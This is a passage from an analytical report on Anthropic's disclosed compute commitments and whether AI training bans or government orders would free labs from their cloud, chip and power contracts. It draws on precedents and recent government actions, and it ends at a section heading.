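CoreWeave has published the wording of two of its contracts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published far less of its contracts' wording, but the commitments it has disclosed are much larger. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, it told investors that it had committed to pay $900.9 billion under purchase agreements and leases, mostly for computing. It can end its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them, so a training ban would leave most of its bills in place. Those bills would total about $17 billion over 90 days or $71 billion over a year, and Anthropic could afford either amount.

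### What Anthropic owes, and when

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public files a Form S-1, which contains a prospectus for investors. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, but left the total of its commitments blank. On November 2 it gave the total as $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). By November 10 the figure was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, the day before it set its share price.

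Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the 2030 figure includes the first year, the bills will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. A pause in 2028 would therefore be much more expensive than the same pause now.

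The total combines cloud contracts with leases of chips and buildings, and many of the leases have not begun. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that start between 2026 and 2028 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The company also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. It excludes that sum from the total because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms.

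### How Anthropic can leave its cloud deals

Anthropic must spend minimum amounts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to the October prospectus, as quoted in Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) gives the amounts and dates from the November 2 amendment. Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that rents out AI chips, is very different.

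| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google's serious, uncured breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's serious, uncured breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's serious, uncured breach; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
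| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, after locked periods ending in January and March 2027 |

A training ban would not put Google, Amazon or Microsoft in breach, because each could still supply everything it had promised. Anthropic would have no right to end the contracts and would still owe the minimum spending. Whether it could postpone some of that spending depends on how often the supplier checks for a shortfall. If Amazon checks every year, and not just at the end of the ten-year term, a pause that caused a shortfall would lead to a bill at the end of that year.

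A government-ordered compute shutdown could leave Anthropic worse placed than OpenAI. OpenAI can end an affected order with CoreWeave after 30 consecutive days without service. Anthropic would have to show a serious breach, and a cloud company that switched off its machines to comply with the government would probably not be in breach. Anthropic could then be unable to leave the contract even though the supplier could not perform it. Whether Anthropic also had to keep paying would depend on unpublished terms.

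The Microsoft agreement gives Anthropic somewhat more flexibility. If an order stopped Microsoft from opening new data centers, Anthropic could cancel the undelivered capacity. This right may cover much of the contract, since the spending period began only in November 2026. It probably doesn't cover machines that Microsoft had delivered and then had to switch off.

### The unpublished terms

Zinner adds that the shortfall payments to Google and Amazon are subject to certain adjustments and exceptions, which could matter a great deal in a shutdown. The most natural adjustment would lower the minimum when the supplier fails to provide capacity, since otherwise Anthropic would have to pay Amazon for capacity that Amazon couldn't supply. An exception for a training ban seems less likely, unless Anthropic's lawyers specifically asked for one.

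The contracts may not be public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits Anthropic attached to its October filing. They include a chip lease, a credit agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out. None of the exhibits is a contract for cloud capacity, so the force majeure clauses in Anthropic's biggest cloud deals remain unknown.

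Google, Amazon and Microsoft publish standard terms for ordinary customers, but these are a weak guide to what Anthropic signed. A standard clause under which force majeure does not excuse payment would show the supplier's opening position. A customer promising $110 billion can negotiate different terms, as OpenAI evidently did with CoreWeave.

Anthropic may have had even more influence, because its cloud suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also own shares in it and buy its models. They would lose money on those shares if they bankrupted Anthropic over a bill it could not pay. In a long pause, renegotiation may be more likely than a lawsuit, whatever the contracts require.

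### SpaceXAI's notice clause

Of the four sets of agreements, only those with SpaceXAI let Anthropic leave without showing fault. Once the locked period ends, either company may cancel for any reason on 90 days' written notice, so the clause would apply equally to a training ban, a compute shutdown order or a requested pause. A lab with such a clause doesn't need to invoke force majeure or frustration of purpose to avoid future bills.

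Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expects in December 2026. At that rate, fees during the three-month notice period would total about $9.3 billion. Giving notice to terminate would save nothing during a 90-day pause, because the notice period would last as long as the pause. In a 12-month pause, giving notice on the first day would avoid nine months of fees, or about $27.9 billion.

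If a ban began this month, Anthropic would have to wait before giving notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that it could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. At full capacity, six months of fees from the start of December would total up to $18.6 billion.

Anthropic had more flexibility in June, when the agreements cost $1.25 billion a month and either company could give notice after the first three months. When the companies expanded the deal, they kept the 90-day clause but moved the earliest date for using it from about August 2026 to January 2027. If they expand it again, they could add another period in which neither can give notice, and a pause might begin during it.

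The clause also lets SpaceXAI end the agreement. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that other customers would easily take the capacity because frontier computing was scarce. A lab that gave notice during a pause might therefore lose the machines for good, perhaps to a competitor. But a national training ban would weaken SpaceX's argument, because many of those other customers would have spare machines.

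Short contracts seem expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that such capacity currently costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year deals. Most of that money probably went to SpaceXAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that SpaceX earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion, from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. It's hard to tell how much of the higher price is for the right to leave, since Anthropic was also buying in a hurry during a shortage.

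### Chips and power

Anthropic is increasingly leasing chips directly and having partners run them in dedicated data centers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent for this program at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. These payments may be the hardest to escape, because equipment leases often have hell-or-high-water clauses, which require the lessee to pay regardless of circumstances.

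They may also be among the easiest to postpone. Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period, and the interest is added to the debt. In a pause, Anthropic could cover this rent with notes instead of cash if it still met the conditions for issuing them. Delaying $1 billion of rent by a year would add about $90 million to the debt at the lower rate.

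Some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements run for 20 years, four times as long as the Broadcom leases. They include take-or-pay payments for computing, and Anthropic also pays the fuel costs, which are uncapped. A pause would cut the fuel bill at a site with its own gas plant, because idle machines use less electricity, but Anthropic would still owe the take-or-pay charge.

### The bills for 90 days and 12 months

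The table spreads each year's commitments evenly, but Anthropic's bills are rising, so a pause late in the year would cost somewhat more than one at the start.

| Bills falling due | 90-day pause | 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| All commitments, year from October 2026 | $17.4 billion | $70.7 billion |
| All commitments, average from October 2027 to December 2030 | $28.9 billion | $117.2 billion |
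| SpaceXAI at full capacity, no notice given | $9.3 billion | $37.2 billion |
| SpaceXAI at full capacity, notice on the first day | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion |

The SpaceXAI fees overlap with the totals above them by an unclear amount, so adding the rows would double-count some spending. Sean calculates that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums average about $34 billion a year. A full year of SpaceXAI fees would bring that to $71 billion, which exceeds the $70.7 billion Anthropic reports and leaves nothing for chips, buildings or power. The cloud minimums may start low and rise later, or Anthropic may have left out the SpaceXAI fees that it could still avoid by giving notice. In the second case, keeping those machines through a year's pause would push its bills well above $70.7 billion.

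These figures are what Anthropic would be billed. The net loss from a training ban would be much smaller, because Anthropic would have paid most of this money anyway and could still use the machines to serve customers. Under a compute shutdown order, the machines would bring in no revenue, although some of the bills might stop.

### How much capacity would a training ban idle?

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue (the cost of serving its customers) was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahn also puts the cost of computing and infrastructure for research and development at $9.7 billion. On those figures, research would account for about 80% of the combined cost.

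But the $9.7 billion can't all be computing, because Anthropic spent $8.9 billion in total on compute and infrastructure in those six months, according to Global Data Center Hub. The larger figure is more likely the whole research budget, including salaries. If all $2.4 billion of the cost of revenue went on computing, the remaining $6.5 billion, or 73% of the compute bill, paid for something other than serving paying customers. Most of that was presumably research, though some may have gone to serving free users.

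A training ban would idle only part of that 73%. Anthropic also uses research computing for small experiments, for testing models and for running Claude for its own staff, all of which a ban on training runs above a certain size would still allow. If the ban idled the full 73%, the bills for idle computing would be about $12.7 billion over 90 days and $51.6 billion over a year. If it idled only half of the research computing, they would be about $6.4 billion and $25.8 billion.

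Anthropic could use some of the idle machines to serve paying customers. It says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available computing power. It has also built software that assigns work across different chips and clouds, which should make the switch easier. However, a cluster designed for training won't always be the cheapest place to serve a model.

Serving customers accounts for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill, so customer demand would have to rise to nearly four times its current level to fill every machine. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. At that pace, demand would take three to four quarters to catch up, even if Anthropic added no machines in the meantime. A 90-day ban would therefore leave much of the training capacity idle, while a year-long ban might leave much less idle.

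That assumes customers keep arriving without better models to attract them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to rivals' stronger models. If Anthropic paused alone, those rivals could slow its growth even more. If every US lab paused, Anthropic would be less likely to lose customers to them, but the glut of capacity would probably push prices down.

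Most customers could also get out of their contracts faster than Anthropic could get out of its compute contracts. Many customer contracts let the customer cut usage or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, equal to 15% of Anthropic's bills for the year from October.

### Whether Anthropic could pay

On September 30, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. It then sold 956,351,354 new shares at $83 each, which raised another $79.4 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). The total was about $211 billion, or three times the bills for the year from October. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit.

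If a training ban lasted a year and Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $17.0 billion a quarter, the company would take in $67.8 billion and owe $70.7 billion on its commitments. Its other costs, excluding computing and a large non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, were running at roughly $22.7 billion a year. The shortfall would be about $25.5 billion, or 12% of the $211 billion. If revenue halved, the shortfall would be about $59 billion, which Anthropic could still cover.

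A total shutdown would be far more dangerous for Anthropic. If it earned nothing and still owed every payment, the first year would cost it about $93 billion. It would run out of money late in the second year, as its commitments rose. This is close to the worst case, because at least some suppliers would probably have to stop charging for machines they had switched off.

Anthropic could not count on its usual backers to cover the shortfall. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer part of that if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon's further $15 billion arrives in stages as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. A pause could slow both revenue and construction, so this money might be unavailable when Anthropic most needed it.

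Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company decides how much computing to buy using a pessimistic growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. This margin for weak demand would also help in a pause. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't slow down alone and wants the whole industry to do so together. Anthropic could pay its compute bills for a year, so they alone don't explain that reluctance. It has more to fear from losing customers to labs that keep training.

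## Government orders and requests to AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The US government has not publicly ordered any lab to stop training, but since April 2025 it has blocked most sales of an Nvidia chip, caused Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and asked three labs to stop researching code-breaking. Each time, it restricted what a company could do with its products or research, but the company's suppliers could still deliver and bill. A training ban would also leave a lab's suppliers free to do so.

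### Nvidia's unsold H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, specifically for China. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export the chip there. Five days later it added that the rule would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the rule allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, and that the H20 had no market outside China.

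Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, about 10% of its revenue for the quarter. In its quarterly report, Nvidia attributed the charge to excess stock and purchase obligations, which are promises to buy from its suppliers. The licence rule stopped Nvidia from selling the chips, but its suppliers could still deliver and Nvidia could still pay them. The charge therefore included the losses Nvidia expected on purchases it no longer needed.

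US sales law would probably have excused Nvidia for not delivering to its Chinese customers, but not for refusing to pay its own suppliers. A lab under a training ban could similarly be excused from its obligations to customers but still have to pay its suppliers.

Nvidia's charge is weaker evidence than a court ruling because it is an accounting estimate and includes stock that Nvidia already owned. Some suppliers may also have privately agreed to smaller orders. Still, the charge shows what a large company with good lawyers expected to lose when a government closed its market.

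Nvidia had first estimated the charge at $5.5 billion, but it reused some materials. A lab could probably reuse much more, because it can move idle chips from training to serving customers. The charge also excludes lost sales. Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next one.

The government later granted some licences, though Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from them by late October 2025, according to Game Industry Library's *NVIDIA 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025). A restriction with no end date had begun to loosen within about six months. Changes like this make it hard for a judge to decide early on whether a halt is temporary.

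### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered even the company's foreign employees.

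*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the US law firm Spencer Fane, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, a notice that an item now needs an export licence. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

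CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown, which could matter in a contract dispute. An American customer who had paid for Fable 5 could argue that Anthropic, not the government, had cut off its access. Anthropic would answer that it had no other way to comply on 90 minutes' notice. That answer is strong for the first evening, but it weakens with each week in which Anthropic could have built a nationality check or restored access to customers it already knew.

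A lab could face the same problem under a training ban. Suppose a ban covers runs above a certain size, and a cautious lab stops all training because it isn't sure how officials will measure size. If the lab then asks a supplier for relief, the supplier could argue that the order caused only part of the halt.

The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, about 19 days after it went offline. In exchange, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and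 gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic's public statements on the episode don't mention any supplier excusing a compute payment. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, so the settlement gave the company another use for its machines.

Anthropic had little reason to expect relief from its compute obligations. The order restricted who could use two of its models, but the company could keep training and serve its older models on the same chips. If its cloud contracts resembled OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, it would still have owed its full fees, because nobody had stopped the supplier from providing compute. A lab with the hypothetical $100-million-a-month contract would have paid about $63 million over the 19 days.

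Even if the government had ordered the machines switched off, 19 days would have been too short to trigger a 30-day termination right like OpenAI's.

Amazon both sells computing power to Anthropic and owns shares in it. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon took its researchers' findings to the White House. Contract law generally stops a party from relying on a failure that it wrongfully caused. If a supplier's report led to a training ban, the lab might try to use this rule to contest the supplier's bill. The lab would probably lose, since reporting a security flaw is lawful and the ban would not stop the lab from paying.

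### What lawyers advised afterwards

Lawyers who wrote about the episode mostly advised companies that buy AI services. Spencer Fane pointed out that ordinary contracts did not clearly provide for the suspension, which was too long to treat as a brief outage with small customer credits but perhaps too short to justify termination. The firm recommended force majeure clauses that expressly address government action, along with reduced fees and eventually a right to terminate.

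Spencer Fane's later article, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), adds government safety findings and mandatory limits on a model's capabilities as triggers. It also suggests that the parties renegotiate if new federal requirements materially change the cost or availability of the service.

Sergei Tokmakov, a California lawyer, made a similar proposal in a July broadcast on Terms.Law. He said sellers should list government action against themselves or their suppliers as force majeure. Buyers can accept this, he said, but should insist that fees stop after a stated period and that they can leave with a refund if an interruption lasts long enough, whatever its cause. He also warned companies in the middle of a supply chain to match the force majeure terms in their supplier and customer contracts, because a company must bear the loss itself if its supplier is excused but its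 customers can still sue.

Labs are in the middle of such a chain. If their customers adopt this advice and their cloud suppliers do not, a government order would cut the labs' revenue sooner and leave their compute bills unchanged. The advice could help labs too, but only if Google, Amazon or CoreWeave gave them the same terms.

The episode has also made it harder to call a government halt unexpected. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). If Anthropic later claimed that a ban had frustrated a contract signed after that warning, the supplier's lawyers would cite the prospectus as evidence that the ban was foreseeable.

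### The request to stop cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, took a less formal approach and asked labs to pause AI research that might break widely used encryption. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story from December 2026, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused such research. Its sources date Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. A day before that story, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

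The request probably had almost no effect on compute contracts, because it covered a single field of research and a lab could use the chips for other work the same day. The labs received the request privately, and the public learned of it only weeks or months later. A requested pause might begin the same way. A lab that wanted to use such a request against a supplier would first have to prove what the agency had asked for and when, perhaps with documents it was not free to disclose.

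The lab would then have to show that it had no real choice. The best precedent is *Eastern Air Lines*, where the court treated a government request for priority as an order. The lab could add that the administration had already forced Anthropic's models offline in June. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several other models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" decisions about such research. OpenAI could cite that as evidence that the NSA was giving instructions.

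The supplier would point out that an executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of export controls nevertheless makes the voluntary system coercive in practice, and says OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. A judge might accept that a lab had little practical freedom to refuse such a request, but the lab would still owe its fees because the request did not stop it from paying.

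The NSA is considering going further, with rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency the first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A binding rule would settle that the lab had no choice but to comply. But it would still restrict the lab's research, not the supplier's machines, so it would do little to reduce what the lab owes for compute.

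### The halts now proposed

Three current proposals go closer to frontier training itself:

- Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would give the government power to block risky training. It would also make labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.
- The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
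- Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. It would also bar AI systems from directing research into them autonomously.

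| Proposal | Addressee | Length | Binding? | Grounds a lab could try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: block on risky training | The lab | Until officials lift it | Yes, if Congress passes the law | Change-in-law or regulatory termination clause; frustration of purpose |
| Amodei: wait before a stronger model helps build the next | The lab | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Yes, if Congress passes the law | Change-in-law clause; temporary frustration |
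| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The US government | None stated | No | None |
| California lawsuit | The five companies sued | Until they can address the risks | Yes, if a judge grants the injunction | Force majeure or change-in-law clause that covers court orders; frustration of purpose |

Amodei's waiting period would be the easiest for a lab to absorb. It would limit the use of a new model in research, and the lab could presumably keep using its older models and serving customers. Even if the whole cluster in the invented contract sat idle, the lab would pay $200 million to $300 million for 60 to 90 days. Frustration would be very hard to argue, because the wait would be short and a lab that knew the rule could schedule around it.

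A block on a single training run could last longer, but the legal excuses generally don't protect a lab that is at fault. If officials blocked a run because the lab's model had failed a safety assessment, the supplier would say the lab was at fault for building a dangerous model. The lab could reply that it had broken no law and that nobody yet knows how to build such models safely. The lab would have a better case if the government stopped every lab at once.

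The California lawsuit would create an even more serious fault problem. The groups allege that the companies violated the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with the use of computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). To win a permanent injunction, the groups would have to persuade the court that the companies broke the law. A lab would then have to ask its supplier for relief from an order caused by its own unlawful conduct. A preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial, would leave the question of fault open for longer.

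The halt could also last indefinitely. Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that the groups seek a halt until the companies can address the risks. According to the complaint, the companies have no realistic plan to do so. An open-ended ban would strengthen a lab's claim of frustration, though the lab could still serve its existing models on the machines.

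The complaint also collects years of warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The groups use these warnings to prove danger, but a cloud supplier could use them to prove that the labs had expected governments or courts to intervene eventually. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is not binding, but a supplier could use it in the same way because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. A lab could answer that expecting regulation in general is different from expecting a particular ban during a particular contract. That answer would be more convincing for OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, which took effect in May 2025, than for a contract signed now.

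All these proposals leave the supplier's duties largely unchanged. The California groups did not sue CoreWeave, so an injunction on the terms they requested would not expressly require CoreWeave to suspend service, and OpenAI's fees would continue. Courts can sometimes punish an outsider who knowingly helps a defendant break an injunction, so a cloud company might refuse to host a forbidden training run, but it could still offer the machines for other work and charge for them.

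The letter asks for "technical and governance tools" but does not say who would operate them. If it eventually led governments to enforce a slowdown by restricting data centers directly, a lab with OpenAI's terms could stop paying for machines that the data center operator had to switch off.

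## Wartime bans: when losing the use of something ends the duty to pay

No court has yet decided whether a halt to AI training releases a lab from its compute bills. The closest precedents come from the two world wars, when governments suddenly banned ordinary business activities, leaving companies with contracts they could no longer use as planned. Courts released an English builder and a California restaurant owner from their contracts, but held a California car dealer to his lease. A lab that can still serve customers on its cluster is in much the same position as the car dealer. One that contracted for a cluster only to train models has a real argument for release, though its supplier could probably defeat it.

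### A reservoir stopped for the war

In July 1914, eleven days before Britain entered the First World War, the Metropolitan Water Board hired the builders Dick, Kerr & Co. to build reservoirs west of London within six years, at a cost of roughly £674,000. In February 1916, the Minister of Munitions ordered them to stop so that their workers and machinery could go to war production. He then had much of the machinery sold. The builders were 18 months into the job, which is also when the training ban begins in the invented contract.

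The Board sued for a declaration that the contract was still binding. It relied on clause 32, which let the project's engineer extend the deadline for difficulties and obstructions "whatsoever and howsoever occasioned". The trial judge agreed that the builders needed only more time. Hansard (1916) records that a member of Parliament then asked the Prime Minister whether he would legislate to define contractors' position, and that the Prime Minister replied that the government was considering it.

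The builders won on appeal, and in November 1917 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously ruled for them again in *Metropolitan Water Board v. Dick, Kerr and Company, Limited* (1918). Lord Finlay held that clause 32 covered ordinary delays, not an interruption so long that it fundamentally changed the conditions of the work. The stoppage had already lasted 21 months and would probably last as long as the war. Most of the six years might be gone before the builders could restart, and by then the conditions for labor and materials might be completely different.

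Lord Dunedin gave more weight to the nature of the interruption. The builders had lost their machinery and would have to buy more at unknown prices. He thought no contractor would have signed a clause that let the Board sell the contractor's machinery, stop the work for that long and then make the contractor start again, so the resumed job would really be a new contract.

The order made the builders' promised work illegal, but a lab's main promise is to pay, which a training ban would not prohibit. The Lords also discussed their earlier decision in *Tamplin*, which involved a contract that looks more like a compute deal. A shipowner had rented out a steamship for five years, and the government requisitioned it partway through. The owner argued that the contract was over, but a narrow majority disagreed.

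Lord Parker, in the majority, reasoned that the contract was for the use of a ship over a period, not for a particular voyage. The owner was entitled to its hire and had no stake in what the customer did with the ship. The contract also mentioned "restraint of princes", an old phrase for government interference, and kept the hire payable during such interference. A cloud company that rents out servers by the month could make both arguments against a lab. But Lord Dunedin suggested that the result might have differed if the government had taken the ship without paying and the owner had then sued the customer for the hire. That situation is closer to a compute shutdown order, in which the lab loses the machines altogether, than to a training ban.

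### Two California contracts from 1941

On August 4, 1941, William Murphy leased a site on Wilshire Boulevard in Beverly Hills for five years. The lease limited him almost entirely to selling and servicing new cars and selling gasoline, and he could not sublet without the landlords' written consent. On January 1, 1942, a few weeks after the United States entered the Second World War, the federal government halted sales of new cars. By January 20 it had relaxed the order to allow sales to the military and other priority buyers.

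Murphy estimated that new cars had made up 90% of his business. The landlords offered to cut his rent if he could not operate profitably, and to let him use or sublet the site for any lawful business, but he left in March.

In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California held that Murphy still owed the rent, less whatever the landlords had collected from new tenants. To be excused from paying, Murphy had to prove that the risk was not reasonably foreseeable and that the lease had lost all or nearly all of its value, and he proved neither. When he signed the lease, a federal statute had allowed the President to direct industry toward defense for more than a year, carmakers were converting their factories, and the public was rushing to buy cars before they became scarce.

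The lease also kept much of its value. Dealers could still sell some new cars, and Murphy was doing so elsewhere in the county. The landlords' waiver opened the site to other businesses, and the landlords rented it out again soon after he left. On the day it decided Murphy's case, the Supreme Court of California applied the same principles to a tire shop, which could also still legally sell its products under restrictions.

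Herman Goodman signed a contract 30 days after Murphy, renting neon signs for the outside of his drive-in restaurant for 36 months. In August 1942, the government banned outdoor lighting in the district between sunset and sunrise. Goodman offered to return the signs, the supplier refused, and he stopped paying. In *20th Century Lites, Inc. v. Goodman* (1944), a California court held that the ban had ended the contract for both sides.

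The supplier pointed out that Goodman could still light the signs by day and that people could read them unlit. The court dismissed these uses as incidental and asked whether the ban had defeated the "primary and principal purpose" of the deal. Goodman had told the supplier's agent that he needed a sign for nighttime because his restaurant was partly hidden on a side street. The agent had then recommended an unusually bright tube that people could see from far away. Night advertising was therefore the purpose of both sides, not just Goodman's private reason for signing. The supplier also complained that it had paid to make and install the signs, but that did not change the result.

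The neon ruling is easier on customers than *Lloyd* because, under it, courts consider the contract's main purpose and disregard minor uses that remain. In *Lloyd*, Traynor warned that a test of merely "substantial" frustration would encourage tenants to abandon their leases whenever regulation hurt their profits. *Lloyd* carries more authority because it came five months later from the state's highest court. But that court doesn't seem to think the neon case was wrong, since it later cited both for the rule that the contract's expected value must be practically destroyed. More recently, a California judge relied on the neon ruling in a contract dispute over the pandemic, the Daily Journal reports.

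Traynor compared two Prohibition-era leases whose wording led to different results. One allowed the tenant to use the premises only as a saloon, and a court released the tenant when alcohol became illegal. The other allowed a "saloon and cigar store" and let the tenant sublet part of the space to a shoeshine business. Prohibition destroyed that tenant's main business, but the tenant still had to pay the rent of $650 a month because it could sell cigars and sublet the shoeshine space. A lab could likewise have to keep paying if its contract mentions inference, even as a secondary use.

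Courts can also reject the defense by describing the shared purpose broadly. In *Brown v. Oshiro*, a tenant argued that the wartime removal of Japanese residents had ended his lease because both sides had intended him to run a Japanese hotel. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court held that the lease was simply for a hotel, which he could still operate. A cloud supplier would likewise argue that it rented the lab a cluster for computing, and that training was only the lab's plan.

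### How long the ban lasts

The government lifted the lighting ban on November 1, 1943, after about 14 months, when Goodman's 36-month contract still had some ten months to run. The court reheard the case to consider whether the ban had only suspended the contract, and held that frustration ends a contract immediately and for good. The court drew on a 1918 US Supreme Court decision about an embargo that kept ships in port. In that case, nobody could have predicted when the submarine threat would end, so the businesses could reasonably treat the embargo as permanent.

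How long people could expect the ban to last when it was ordered therefore matters as much as how long it actually lasted. A ban "until further notice" gives a lab a better argument than a ban announced for exactly one year, even if the government lifts the open-ended ban after ten months.

| Halt | Time left on the contract | Length of the halt | Share of the remaining time | Effect, judging by duration alone |
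|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the reservoir | 54 months | 21 months by the final judgment, with no end in sight | 39% or more | Contract ended |
| Night lighting | About 25 months | About 14 months, open-ended at the start | 56% | Contract ended |
| 90-day training ban | 42 months | 3 months | 7% | Contract very likely continues |
| One-year training ban, fixed in advance | 42 months | 12 months | 29% | Contract probably continues |
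| Training ban with no end date | 42 months | Unknown | Possibly all of it | Contract could end |

These shares overstate the lab's case somewhat. The reservoir was a single project, so the delay would have pushed all the remaining work into a different market. A lab uses the compute it contracted for month by month, and after a one-year ban it would still have 30 ordinary months left. In *Tamplin*, Lord Loreburn held that the shipping contract was still in force partly because the ship might be free again for many months before the five years ran out.

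Labs' current voluntary pauses are much shorter. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but it would be only about 3% of the time left on the invented contract. Anthropic also chose the delay, and frustration does not cover a party's own decisions.

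### A cluster that can still serve customers
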